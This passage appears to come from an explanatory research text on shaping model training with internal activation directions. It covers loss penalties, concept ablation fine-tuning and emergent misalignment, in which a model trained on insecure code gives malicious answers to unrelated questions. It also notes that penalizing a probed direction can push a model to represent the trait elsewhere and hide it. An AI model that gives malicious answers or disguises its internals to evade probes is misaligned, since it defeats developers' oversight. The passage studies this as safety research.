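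They also tried adding a penalty to the training loss for movement along the direction, which is much closer to training on a probe. The penalty was less effective, and they suspected that the models had learned to represent the trait along other directions. If so, a direction can be a poor target for a penalty even if it passes a steering test.

In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced a related method called concept ablation fine-tuning. Researchers look for directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts and remove those directions throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. The finished model runs without any intervention. The main test was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The method made misaligned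 answers about ten times rarer, and the model still learned the coding task. The researchers chose the directions by interpreting the text that activated them, not by testing how well the directions steered the model.

Both results suggest that developers can use internal directions to shape what a model learns. They provide weaker support for rewarding high scores on a causally tested direction. Rewarding or penalizing the score creates an incentive for the model to disguise the direction, and that incentive is absent when researchers add or remove the direction themselves.

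The claim that causally chosen directions make better training targets rests mainly on steering results and on arguments about what training would do. A direct test would compare training on two directions that have equal probe accuracy but differ in how well they steer honesty. The probe-training experiments by Yeung and Ramaswamy, Wehner and Fritz, and Fel and colleagues did not make this comparison, and neither did the two projects from 2025.
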